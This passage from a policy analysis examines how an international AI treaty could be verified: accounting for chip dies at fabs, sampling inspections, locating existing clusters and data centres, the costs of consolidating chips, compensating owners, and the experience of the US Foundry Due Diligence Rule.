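Without access to the scrap, inspectors could detect missing dies only from a pattern over time. Suppose they can estimate the yield independently, but are typically off by one percentage point a month in either direction. Then 6,000 dies missing in a single month would look like ordinary error. Over a year the random errors partly cancel, leaving a typical total error of about 21,000 dies, while a fab that hid 6,000 every month would have hidden 72,000. The running total would reveal the diversion, but most of the chips would have been gone for months.

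### How many chips to check

Once each chip has an identity, inspectors can check a random sample instead of all of them. Baker describes a procedure from 2023 work by the researcher Yonadav Shavit. Inspectors pick identities at random from a facility's list, the operator leads them to those chips, and the inspectors check that each one is there.

If a fraction f of the listed chips is missing, a single check fails to reveal it with probability 1 − f, and n checks all fail with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore

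1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1 per cent of the chips are missing, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The number of checks needed for 95 per cent confidence is roughly three divided by the missing fraction. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 50,000.

The inspection burden depends on how small a missing fraction of chips would be dangerous. Baker assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and that the world might one day have 2.5 billion suitable chips. Inspectors would then have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the violation. Baker estimates that nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examine about 140,000 items a year when they take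 inventories. Inspecting chips would be a heavy burden, but not vastly larger than the one states already accept.

Today's stock is much smaller. If we treat it as 15 million chips, about 3,500 checks would give a 90 per cent chance of noticing that 10,000 were missing. Inspectors would need to check about two million to have the same chance of noticing the loss of one group of 16. Sampling can therefore detect the theft of a data centre's worth of chips with a small number of checks, but it is an impractical way to enforce the MIRI draft's lowest limit.

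The formula also assumes that every listed chip is equally likely to be sampled and that inspectors can tell when one is missing. An operator might claim that the requested chips had just been shipped, so Baker suggests requiring sites to hold chips for a minimum period before sending them on. Inspecting at short notice would leave less time to borrow chips from elsewhere. Some records will also contain innocent mistakes. If one honest record in a thousand is wrong, a sample of 300 will contain at least one such error about a quarter of the time, and somebody has to decide whether it is a sign of cheating.

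Sampling a data centre's list would not find the 6,000 dies in the example, because the fab wrote them off before anyone gave them an identifier. Inspectors would have to sample the scrap to find them.

### Missile gates and nuclear accounts

Baker's guards at the gate have a precedent in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up most intermediate-range nuclear missiles. For thirteen years, each side could keep inspectors outside a plant where the other had made such missiles. The inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle big enough to carry one, and in some cases X-ray it, but according to Scher and colleagues they could not enter the plant. The inspections therefore revealed little about how the other side built its missiles, and this secrecy is the method's main attraction for a chip company.

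Guarding the gate of the missile plant worked because missiles are large. The 6,000 dies in the example would come from about 140 wafers, which fit in six ordinary carrying cases. A guard looking only for big vehicles would miss them, so a chip fab would need controls on staff, parcels and waste as well as on lorries. The purpose also differs, because a chip fab lawfully sends out AI chips or wafers every day. The guard has to know whether each load matches the records, whereas at the missile plant a single banned missile leaving the gate would have been a violation.

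Scher and colleagues write that chip production is complicated to monitor because one cannot easily tell from the outside what a chip does, but also that AI chips are easy to tell apart from phone chips. These claims seem to conflict, but both can be true at different stages of production. A finished AI chip is hard to mistake, while a closed case of wafers could contain almost any kind of chip. Gate monitoring should therefore work better at a packaging plant than at a logic fab.

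The missile inspections also had an end date, and they had stopped by the time Russia developed a missile that broke the treaty. The United States accused Russia about five years after development began. Baker still judges that the United States probably discovered the missile before it gave Russia a substantial advantage. A fab can make chips for decades, so gate monitoring that lapsed after thirteen years would leave a gap at a time when everyone had come to trust the accounts.

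Nuclear accounting is the closer parallel. States that have agreed not to build nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and the IAEA checks the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. The agency reports using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert enough material to matter for a weapon from a declared site under the agency's full safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to.

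Finished chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because each is a single, identifiable object. Nuclear plants handle much of their material as powder, liquid or gas, which inspectors have to weigh and sample, and some of it sticks to the pipes. Before the dies are cut and packaged, though, a chip fab's unknown yield causes much the same accounting problem as these losses do in a nuclear plant.

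Missing nuclear material, however, is easier to find than missing AI chips because it gives off radiation that instruments can detect. Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen chips to be hard to find because they have no such distinctive physical property and look like other computers from a distance.

The other difference is that the dangerous number of chips falls as algorithms improve, unless the research ban works, whereas the amount of material a nuclear bomb requires stays the same. An accounting error that was harmless when the agreement began might hide enough chips for a violation a few years later, and any chips already missing, if they still worked, would have become more dangerous. Inspectors would have to tighten their tolerances every year to provide the same assurance.

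### Phone chips and trade secrets

At a fab that also makes phone chips, inspectors have to account for every wafer on the relevant production lines, because counting only those labelled as AI chips would mean trusting the labels. The records for the other wafers need not be very detailed. Inspectors could confirm from the mask logs that a batch was for phones, pull a few wafers partway through production, and check the size and pattern of the dies, since a phone processor is far smaller than the main die of an AI chip.

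The inspectorate for the chemical weapons ban offers a model for dividing inspection effort. It sorts chemicals into three classes by risk, and, as Wasil and colleagues describe, the length and intensity of an inspection depend on the class. Inspectors could likewise monitor a fab's AI-chip lines permanently and visit its phone-chip lines occasionally. Occasional visits would be safe only if moving a set of AI masks to a phone-chip line left traces in the logs.

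If inspectors counted HBM and packaging strictly, they could tolerate more uncertainty at a mixed fab, because with current designs a stray logic die still needs both to become an AI chip. If somebody built a competitive AI chip with ordinary memory and simpler packaging, inspectors would miss it at the stages where counting is easiest and would have to rely entirely on monitoring the logic fab.

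This monitoring would expose information that chip companies guard closely. A fab's yield reveals its costs and how well its process works, its mask logs reveal its customers' orders, and the layout of its machines may reveal how it does things that competitors cannot. The problem would be worst at TSMC, where, under an agreement led by the United States and China, Chinese inspectors might check the yield of processes that SMIC is trying to match. American export rules already require foundries to look into some of their customers, but giving production data to a rival's government would go much further.

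*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the openness needed to prove compliance is thought to leave a state less secure. For checking what AI chips compute, it suggests a data centre that both sides have verified, which takes in sensitive data and releases little beyond the result. The same arrangement might suit factory records. The fab would send its wafer and test logs to a computer that both sides had examined, and inspectors would learn whether the account balanced without seeing the yield. This would reduce what inspectors saw, but they would still have to visit the fab to compare some of the logs with real wafers and scrap.

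Another, simpler precaution is to have the host's staff accompany inspectors at all times, as in nuclear arms control. The IAEA also publishes guidance on designing plants so that they are easier and cheaper to inspect, and a company planning a new fab could put the counting points where visitors would see little else. Existing fabs would have to rely on screens, escorts and agreed routes. Chip companies may accept cameras at the gate well before they accept instruments on the machines, but small objects are easiest to miss there.

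### Fabs that nobody declared

Good accounting at declared factories gives a state that wants to cheat a reason to make chips at secret ones. The same thing happened with nuclear material, and the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to find secret ones. Baker looked at the four countries where the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities, and its routine procedures did not provide the main lead in any of them. The agency learned of the facilities in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War.

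A secret fab for advanced chips should be harder to build than a secret nuclear plant. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips, and that hundreds to thousands of people can contribute to AI development, chip design or fabrication. They think tracking critical equipment, such as EUV machines, could probably prevent covert production for years, unless highly capable AI helps someone find another way to make chips. Baker also proposes that inspectors monitor fab suppliers' sales and that intelligence agencies look for construction on satellite images. A hidden logic fab would also need HBM and packaging, so its owner would have to hide three kinds of plant or take parts from a declared one, where they should show up as missing.

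Inspectors would then have to visit the suspected sites. The IAEA's older agreements allowed special inspections, but in practice the agency made them only when it already had credible evidence of a violation, so they were rare. When Israel bombed a building in Syria in 2007 and the press speculated that it had housed a reactor, the agency made no special inspection. Later agreements made it much easier to visit suspect sites. The MIRI draft provides for challenge inspections, in which one party asks for a visit to a site it suspects. For chip fabs, these inspections would need to be similarly easy to obtain, because a satellite image of a large, clean, power-hungry building is unlikely to show what it makes.

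## Finding existing chips and moving them into declared facilities

Monitoring factories would not cover chips that companies bought before the agreement began. Chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), well above Epoch's January estimate of 15 million. Perhaps 16 million were running, and the rest were in transit or waiting for installation. Nine more months of sales at the late-2025 rate would have added over 13 million. Under the MIRI draft, each state would have to find its share.

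### The register and the rules for moving chips

Article V gives states 120 days to submit a register of their covered clusters. It would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the network links between them, which affect how large a job the chips can do together. At late-2025 rates, owners would receive about 4.5 million new H100-equivalents between 90-day updates, so officials would have to use the notices of individual transfers to keep the register current.

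The 14-day notice rule would cover moves within a country as well as exports. For a move across a border, both states would settle the route and custody arrangements with the agreement's technical body. In an emergency, such as a fire, a state could move the chips first and report the move as soon as practicable. The technical body would then check that the transfer had happened as reported.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that a registry of uniquely identified chips is feasible in the near term, and that customs data can already be analysed to spot countries through which smugglers route chips. Registering chips already in use would require someone to visit the data centre and read their serial numbers.

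Officials would have to supervise the destruction of broken chips before certifying it, and owners would need permission to salvage or resell any parts. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site. These rules would stop a cheat from claiming that a missing chip had been scrapped, but honest owners would have to store and guard broken chips until an official arrived.

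### A timetable with two deadlines

An appendix to the draft sets out a plan that starts with the largest clusters, because they could reach the training limits soonest and are easiest to find. The last column of the table shows how long the smallest cluster in each band would take to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the draft's training ban begins.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Deadline in the appendix | Time to reach a banned run |
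|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines closely match the training times only for the smallest cluster in each band. A cluster of 9,000 H100s could finish a banned run in 31 hours, more than a week before its deadline.

On the first day, domestic officials and foreign inspectors would go to the largest sites to stop anyone from taking chips away, while aircraft watched for suspicious activity. The data centres would keep running. Over the next nine days, officials would look for clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by checking server makers' sales records and interviewing people who build and maintain data centres. By day 100 they should have found every cluster above 100, and trucks would be moving the smaller clusters to secured sites. The remaining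 time, up to two years, would go to clusters between 16 and 100.

Article V is much stricter than the appendix. It gives each state 120 days to locate, list and consolidate all covered clusters, so a state that followed the appendix exactly would be in breach on day 121. The two are partly reconcilable, because under the appendix owners should have reported every covered cluster by day 100. The register could then be formally complete while officials kept looking for owners who hadn't reported. The physical moves are harder to reconcile, since the appendix mostly gives dates for registering clusters and has no final date for relocating them. Separate deadlines for reporting, monitoring and moving would solve this. But a slower schedule gives states more time to hide chips, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

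The appendix is also unclear about which clusters have to move. Data centres above 10,000 H100-equivalents can stay where they are if inspectors can secure them, and clusters below 1,000 must move to a bigger site. The appendix gives no explicit rule for sizes in between. The plan would put these clusters under monitoring by day 10 and later mentions relocation only for clusters below 1,000, so they can probably stay if the site is secure enough. An owner of 5,000 H100s, which cost about $156 million at 2025 prices, would need a clearer rule to decide whether to install cameras or look for space elsewhere.

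### How many chips can be traced

Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies as a group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of this remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

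The numbers come from Epoch AI and match its totals in H100-equivalents, so the count of physical chips is lower. They stop at the end of 2025. The bound is less certain than it looks, because it is a small difference between large estimates. Most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales have error ranges of about a factor of two. An error of 10 per cent in the world total would be two million H100-equivalents, twice the number supposedly unaccounted for.

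Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips but not where they are, and American cloud companies often build abroad. The Chinese total also omits smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 100,000 smuggled chips reached China in 2024. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 to one million H100s had been smuggled into China by 2025.

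Ownership of AI chips is concentrated enough to help inspectors considerably. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Inspectors could start with these five companies' asset lists and spend most of their effort on other owners. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this advantage could shrink if sellers keep distributing chips to many small buyers. It suggests that governments limit direct sales to such buyers and encourage them to rent cloud computing instead. This policy would have to start well before an agreement.

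Researchers have also located many of the chips. Epoch AI, a small research group, tripled the share of world capacity it could locate in about a year, using mostly satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 15 per cent, at 13 large American sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite this figure, which is now out of date. By September 2026, *AI data centers* put the coverage at 44 per cent, across 86 sites. *Methodology* gives 46 per cent for 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79, and the database now lists 99 sites.

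The other half of the world's capacity may not be hidden. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, mostly in the United States, and expects that many data centres below 100 MW are missing from its data. A government that can demand sales records and electricity bills should find much more of the capacity within its own borders. It is less clear how much it could confirm about another country whose government did not want to help.

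### How small a data centre can be found

Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts (MW), but that detection is much less reliable below that. They equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

The main clue is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres but would need large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s could use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A hundred H100s would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, and nothing outside would reveal what it held.

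The 10 MW limit is based on one researcher's image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5 to 3.2 MW). Four misses are weak evidence for a threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort, or an intelligence agency, might find smaller sites. Larger data centres can also be hard to identify by their cooling equipment. Epoch AI points out that Amazon's standard data centre can house tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside. An analyst would have to rely on other signs, such as rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

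A site at the limit can also hold more computing power as chips become more efficient. The largest site in Epoch AI's database, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW of power for its computing equipment. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would hold almost 12,000 H100-equivalents.

Electricity records have a similar limit, because they make large data centres easier to find than small ones. AI data centres draw a steady load day and night, unlike most shops and offices. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 MW worldwide, few enough to visit. The same source estimates 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, the power that a hundred H100s would need. Millions of ordinary commercial customers each use about as much electricity as a data centre of that size.

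This assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government were hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents going undetected, though they think hiding one near the upper end of that range would be difficult. Investigators would then depend more on sales records, informants and whistleblowers. These sources are also scarcer for smaller data centres, which have fewer employees and suppliers.

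Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to be able to find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They call it "unclear" whether agencies could find sites of 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Yet their plan would have officials find every site above 1,000 within ten days. That may be realistic for companies that keep accurate records and comply with legal demands. It offers little assurance about a government that is hiding its own chips, because satellites would probably miss a site of around 1,000 and foreign inspectors would rely on records that government controls.

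Even at a known site, images do not show how many chips are inside. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its estimates of a site's computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A state could therefore declare 100,000 H100-equivalents and keep another 40,000 in the same buildings without anything looking wrong from above, so inspectors have to go in and count the chips.

### What large data centres would lose

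Most of the world's AI chips are already in large data centres, whose owners would have to let inspectors install cameras, tamper-evident seals and other security equipment. Scher and colleagues do not estimate the cost, but the expense of the equipment would probably matter less than any interruption to the data centres' work.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, models the finances of a hypothetical new 100 MW data centre. At full capacity the site would earn nearly $200 million a month, or about $6.5 million a day. A security refit that forced it to close for a week would cost more than $45 million in revenue.

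The same model estimates that opening such a site three months late in the United States reduces its lifetime value by $178 million, six months late by $353 million, and a year late by $543 million, or about 5.5 per cent of a total value near $10 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less than the one-year delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, and the results depend on assumptions such as a rental price of $10 per hour for each Nvidia GB200 and 70 per cent use.

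These figures apply to data centres that are still under construction when an agreement begins and have to wait for approval. They would badly understate the cost of closing one that is already running. Opening late mostly postpones revenue, and the owner may not have bought the chips yet. The owner of a running site has already paid for its chips, which lose value while they sit idle. Closing the site for three months would lose almost $600 million in revenue, over three times the modelled cost of a three-month delay.

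The limits on how owners may use their chips could cost them more than any of this. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the draft would prohibit much of that work. If AI companies rented less, prices would fall for every data centre. In the Carnegie model, a 5 per cent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 per cent to a site's value. If a fall in revenue has a similar effect in reverse, a 10 per cent fall would cut the value by about 17 per cent, three times as much as opening a year late.

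Article V also asks states to avoid keeping AI chips alongside other computers, except for equipment that supports the chips, because mixing them makes it harder to verify what the chips are doing. Cloud companies commonly keep both in the same data centre, so separating them might require new halls and network links and disrupt operations for a time. Scher and colleagues concede that the separation is not strictly necessary and that the inconvenience may outweigh the benefit. Since the draft only requires states to "aim" for it, this is an obvious provision to drop in negotiations.

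### Finding room for the smaller clusters

The owners of smaller clusters would need space in somebody else's data centre. Epoch AI estimates that land, buildings and utilities cost $12 billion per gigawatt of power supplied to computing hardware. At one kilowatt per H100, that is $12,000 for each relocated chip, over a third of the chip's 2025 price.

New buildings would also come too late. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project with permits and a plan for power takes about 24 months to start operating in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Under Article V's deadline of 120 days, the chips would have to go into existing space or wait in storage. Even the appendix's two years would be too short for new buildings in Germany. Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare receiving sites before the agreement takes effect. Given these construction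 times, governments would probably have to begin years ahead.

The cost of the waiting depends on the rental price of an H100. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If the average was around 900,000, it paid about $2 an hour for each. Epoch AI reports that prices rose by about 30 per cent in 2026, so $2.50 is a reasonable assumption, though a small customer might pay more than OpenAI.

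At that price and 70 per cent use, leaving an H100 idle for a year costs about $15,300 in lost computing. After nine or ten months, the loss equals the cost of building space to house the chip. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 had to move. Building space for them would cost $12 billion, and leaving them idle for a year would cost another $15 billion.

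Once the chips were running again, their owners would use them over a network. This would change little for many users. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users of AI chips, own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Remote use would be harder for a hospital that must keep patient records on its own premises, or for a laboratory whose chips process data directly from an instrument. Scher and colleagues also want the receiving sites to have bandwidth limiters, which restrict how much data can flow through a connection. If these limited the link to the outside, they would slow down owners who had to send large amounts of data to their chips.

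### Moving a hundred chips or leaving them in place

A hundred H100s cost about $3.1 million at 2025 prices and use roughly 100 kilowatts. Under the appendix, a university laboratory with that many would have to send them to a larger site. The alternative is to declare the laboratory itself and monitor the chips there.

The laboratory could keep working during the 14 days' notice, so it would lose computing time only once technicians unplug the servers. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. If the move takes three weeks, the laboratory loses about $88,000 worth of computing at $2.50 an hour and 70 per cent use. The other prices in this example are assumptions not based on market quotations. Packing, insured transport and reinstallation cost $50,000. The new site charges $200 a month per kilowatt for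 space and cooling, or $240,000 a year, and a fast connection with some technical help costs $30,000 a year. The example also assumes that electricity costs the same in both places and that the old room brings in no money.

Monitoring the chips in the laboratory would require cameras, seals and network equipment, assumed in this example to cost $100,000. The running cost depends on how often inspectors must be there. Four visits a year, one for each register update, might cost $40,000. Keeping one inspector there day and night would take about five people working in shifts, at $150,000 each. The draft would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to chips, but it does not specify whether an inspector must always be present.

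| Costs for 100 H100s, assumed for illustration | Move to a larger site | Stay, with four visits a year | Stay, with an inspector always present |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off costs | $138,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Yearly hosting and connection | $270,000 | – | – |
| Yearly inspection | $7,500 | $40,000 | $750,000 |
| First year in total | $416,000 | $140,000 | $850,000 |
| Each later year | $278,000 | $40,000 | $750,000 |

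Inspection costs so little at the larger site because a hundred clusters of this size share the same five inspectors, which is the best economic argument for consolidation. In the first year, moving the chips costs half as much as guarding them where they are if verification needs constant human presence, but about three times as much if cameras and occasional visits are enough. The comparison depends mostly on how well equipment can replace inspectors. If installation took three months instead of three weeks, the first-year cost of moving would rise to about $711,000, still less than constant guarding.

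Moving chips also changes who pays. The laboratory would bear nearly all the costs in the first column unless somebody compensated it, whereas an international inspectorate would normally pay its own inspectors. So governments could make the agreement look cheap by ordering small owners to move their chips.

### Compensation

Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might use the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A government that bought the laboratory's chips would clearly have to pay for them. Under the draft, however, the laboratory would keep its chips and continue using them elsewhere. American courts usually require payment when the government takes possession of property, but often do not when it restricts how the owner may use it. An order to move chips into a monitored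 building has elements of both, so owners could face a long dispute over whether the government owed them anything.

They could also argue about the amount. Chips would be worth less once an agreement had banned most large training runs, so a payment based on the price afterwards would leave owners with much of the loss. Companies also sometimes use AI data centres as security for loans or share ownership with outside investors, and those lenders or investors might object to the chips being removed.

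Congress could avoid some of these disputes by setting up a payment scheme in advance. Scher and colleagues propose that governments either buy chips or pay owners to keep them in monitored facilities, with cheap electricity as one inducement. At the 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in the Carnegie model, free electricity for the hundred H100s would be worth about $66,000 a year, roughly a quarter of the yearly cost after the move. Full compensation would cost more but would also help with detection, because an owner who expects to lose several hundred thousand dollars has a reason not to report the chips. Scher and colleagues rate such schemes as very useful for finding clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, which satellites cannot detect.

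### Many chips in one place

Gathering chips makes them easier to destroy, which is partly the intention, because Scher and colleagues want other states to be able to watch the sites and disable them if their owner violates the agreement. But a rival could also use a register of the chips' locations in an ordinary war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say many commercial insurance policies exclude losses like the Iranian drone strike on an Amazon data centre. They cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover.

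In their model, premiums during a prolonged war are 1 per cent of a site's construction and equipment cost each year. A 100 MW site costs about $3 billion on Epoch AI's figures, so the premium would be $30 million a year. Most countries are not at war and would pay far less, but a fire or power failure at a consolidated site would also affect many more users. Owners could reduce that risk by spreading their chips over several declared facilities, but inspectors would then have more sites to visit.

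Consolidation could also shorten breakout time. A hundred separate clusters of a hundred H100s would each need 117 days to reach the draft's limit on training. If a government moved them all into one building, then expelled the inspectors and connected the chips, the combined cluster could reach the limit in little more than a day. The inspectors would know immediately that something was wrong, which they might not if the chips were scattered, but other states would have little time to respond. Receiving sites would therefore need to keep the clusters on separate networks and limit the data passing between them, so that a government would have to rewire the building before using all the chips together.

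## What fabricators would have to pay for or give up

Monitoring and caps would fall mainly on the companies that make new chips, not on chip owners. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and might lead to leaks of sensitive information. The table lists the main costs.

| Cost | Cause | Who pays first | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | Cameras and sensors at gates, machines and scrap stores | Fabricator, unless the inspectorate buys them | One-off, then yearly upkeep |
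| Inspectors' access | Visits to clean rooms, interrupted work | Fabricator | Yearly |
| Records | Accounts of wafers, dies and memory stacks; checks on customers | Fabricator and packager | One-off software, then per batch |
| Staff | Escorts, compliance officers, engineers who answer queries | Fabricator and packager | Yearly |
| Security | Guarded scrap and shipments | Fabricator and packager | Yearly and per shipment |
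| Shipping delays | Notice, tests and approval before chips move | Whoever owns the chips | Per chip |
| Exposed trade secrets | Inspectors see yields, orders and layouts | Fabricator and its customers | One-off, but irreversible |
| Lost sales to non-parties | Trade restrictions | Chip and equipment companies | Yearly |
| Idle capacity | Production cap | Fabricators and their suppliers | Yearly, until plants convert or close |
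| Separate lines for AI chips | Easier accounting | Mostly logic fabs | One-off, then yearly loss of flexibility |
| Lost returns on research | Ban on better AI chips | Designers, leading fabs, equipment makers | One-off write-off, then yearly |

A foundry with few competitors could pass much of this cost on to chip designers through higher prices, and the designers could pass it on to data centres.

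### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

The closest evidence on paperwork comes from an American export control, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025, which makes foundries and packaging companies check who their customers are and what they are ordering. A diversion of chips to Huawei, which was under heavy American sanctions, prompted the rule. Alper reported for Reuters that TSMC had made chips for the Chinese designer Sophgo that later turned up in Huawei's AI processors.

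The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, explains how a foundry could miss such an order in the rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A customer could lie about a chip's performance, and its contract might forbid the foundry to analyse the design file. The customer could also order a modest die and have another company package it into a more powerful chip. Under existing guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but BIS had found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits.

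Under the rule, BIS presumes that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or better is a controlled data-centre chip, which the foundry may not ship without a licence. The foundry can overcome this presumption in three ways. A designer that BIS has approved or authorised can vouch for the chip. A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, can certify that it has too few transistors to be covered, or an approved packaging company can certify the same thing. The limit is 30 to 40 billion transistors, depending on the year and on whether the chip has HBM.

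BIS started with 33 approved designers and 24 approved packagers. Other designers from Taiwan or close American allies could count as authorised if they gave the foundry certain information. The foundry then had to complete a vetting form for each of them and report its sales of controlled chips every quarter. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that fabs do most of the compliance work. It adds that the rule covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI, as inspection of a mixed fab would.

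BIS estimated that the rule would generate 375 more licence applications a year, at 29.4 minutes each, and 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in all. Together that is about 570 hours for the whole industry, or a third of one employee's working year. At an assumed $150 an hour, those hours would cost about $85,000.

This estimate is almost useless as a guide to the real burden. It allows less than 14 minutes per submission, which might be enough to fill in a form but not to find out who really owns a customer. It also doesn't seem to rest on measurement, since BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gives the same 385 hours for only 20 additional approved designers, or about 19 hours each. That extension moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026, partly because BIS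 needed more time to process applications.

### What the industry objected to

Several of the complaints in the trade body SIA's *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association On The Interim Final Rule* (2025) concern chips that nobody would use for AI. Foundries often put prototypes from several customers on one wafer to share the cost, with perhaps a few hundred dies of each design. SIA calls the burden of checking each submission substantial and wants these wafers exempted. It also wants an exemption for the test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process, which may go out for packaging and then return to the foundry.

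A treaty would have to define such exemptions more carefully. As a fallback, SIA suggested exempting up to 600 loose dies per customer in each prototype run. If those were full-sized AI dies, they could make up 37 unmonitored groups of 16 chips under the MIRI draft. An exemption would need to limit transistors as well as dies. It would also have to say whether the limit includes dummy transistors, which do no computing but which designers add to make manufacturing more even. SIA complains that the current rule does not say whether they count.

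Another objection is that a foundry must sometimes obtain the packager's certificate before it ships the wafers, so the packager has to vouch for the finished chip before receiving them. Inspectors could avoid this by accepting a provisional declaration at the fab and checking it after packaging. That would add little work if they were already counting chips at the packaging plant.

### A rule in force but in doubt

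For about eighteen months, companies could not be sure how far BIS would enforce the rule. The rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, another January 2025 regulation, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. If a foundry needed no licence to ship an AI chip to a front company in a third country, BIS's presumption that the chip was controlled mattered little.

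Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), from an American law firm, treats the foundry rule as still in effect. But in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the committee's senior minority member described a loophole still open in the rule. In August the chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked BIS to state clearly that the rule still applied.

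BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and tightened the foundry rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), foundries and packagers now have fewer ways to clear chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and the remaining ways depend on where the designer or its parent company is based. 이's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026) reports that the change sharply cuts back a fast track for orders from designers in third countries and is affecting Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies.

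The rule seems to have changed behaviour despite the doubts. CSIS cites reports that TSMC stopped shipping orders bound for packaging plants in China, even when an approved company ran the plant. But the House Select Committee on China found that Chinese firms were evading foundries' checks through shell companies. A foundry can therefore spend money on compliance and turn away customers without stopping diversion.

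Penalties give companies a reason to turn away doubtful orders. The German company Bosch is to pay a $36 million penalty over $72 million in illicit sales, in a case involving controlled goods and software sold to Huawei (Morales, 2026). The penalty is half the value of the sales, so it may well exceed the profit. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that penalties in export-control cases have risen eighteen-fold since the previous administration, and that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling. A foundry facing such risks might refuse an honest small designer because it could not quickly establish who owned the firm. That lost business is also a compliance cost, which estimates based only on paperwork would omit.

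### Inspectors in the factory

The American rule requires little physical inspection, so it offers no evidence on the cost of cameras, escorts or inspectors in clean rooms. Escorting four inspectors day and night would take about twenty people working in shifts. At an assumed $150,000 each, their wages would come to $3 million a year. TSMC's Arizona fab made a profit of about $140 million in one quarter of 2025, so a successful fab could easily afford the escorts.

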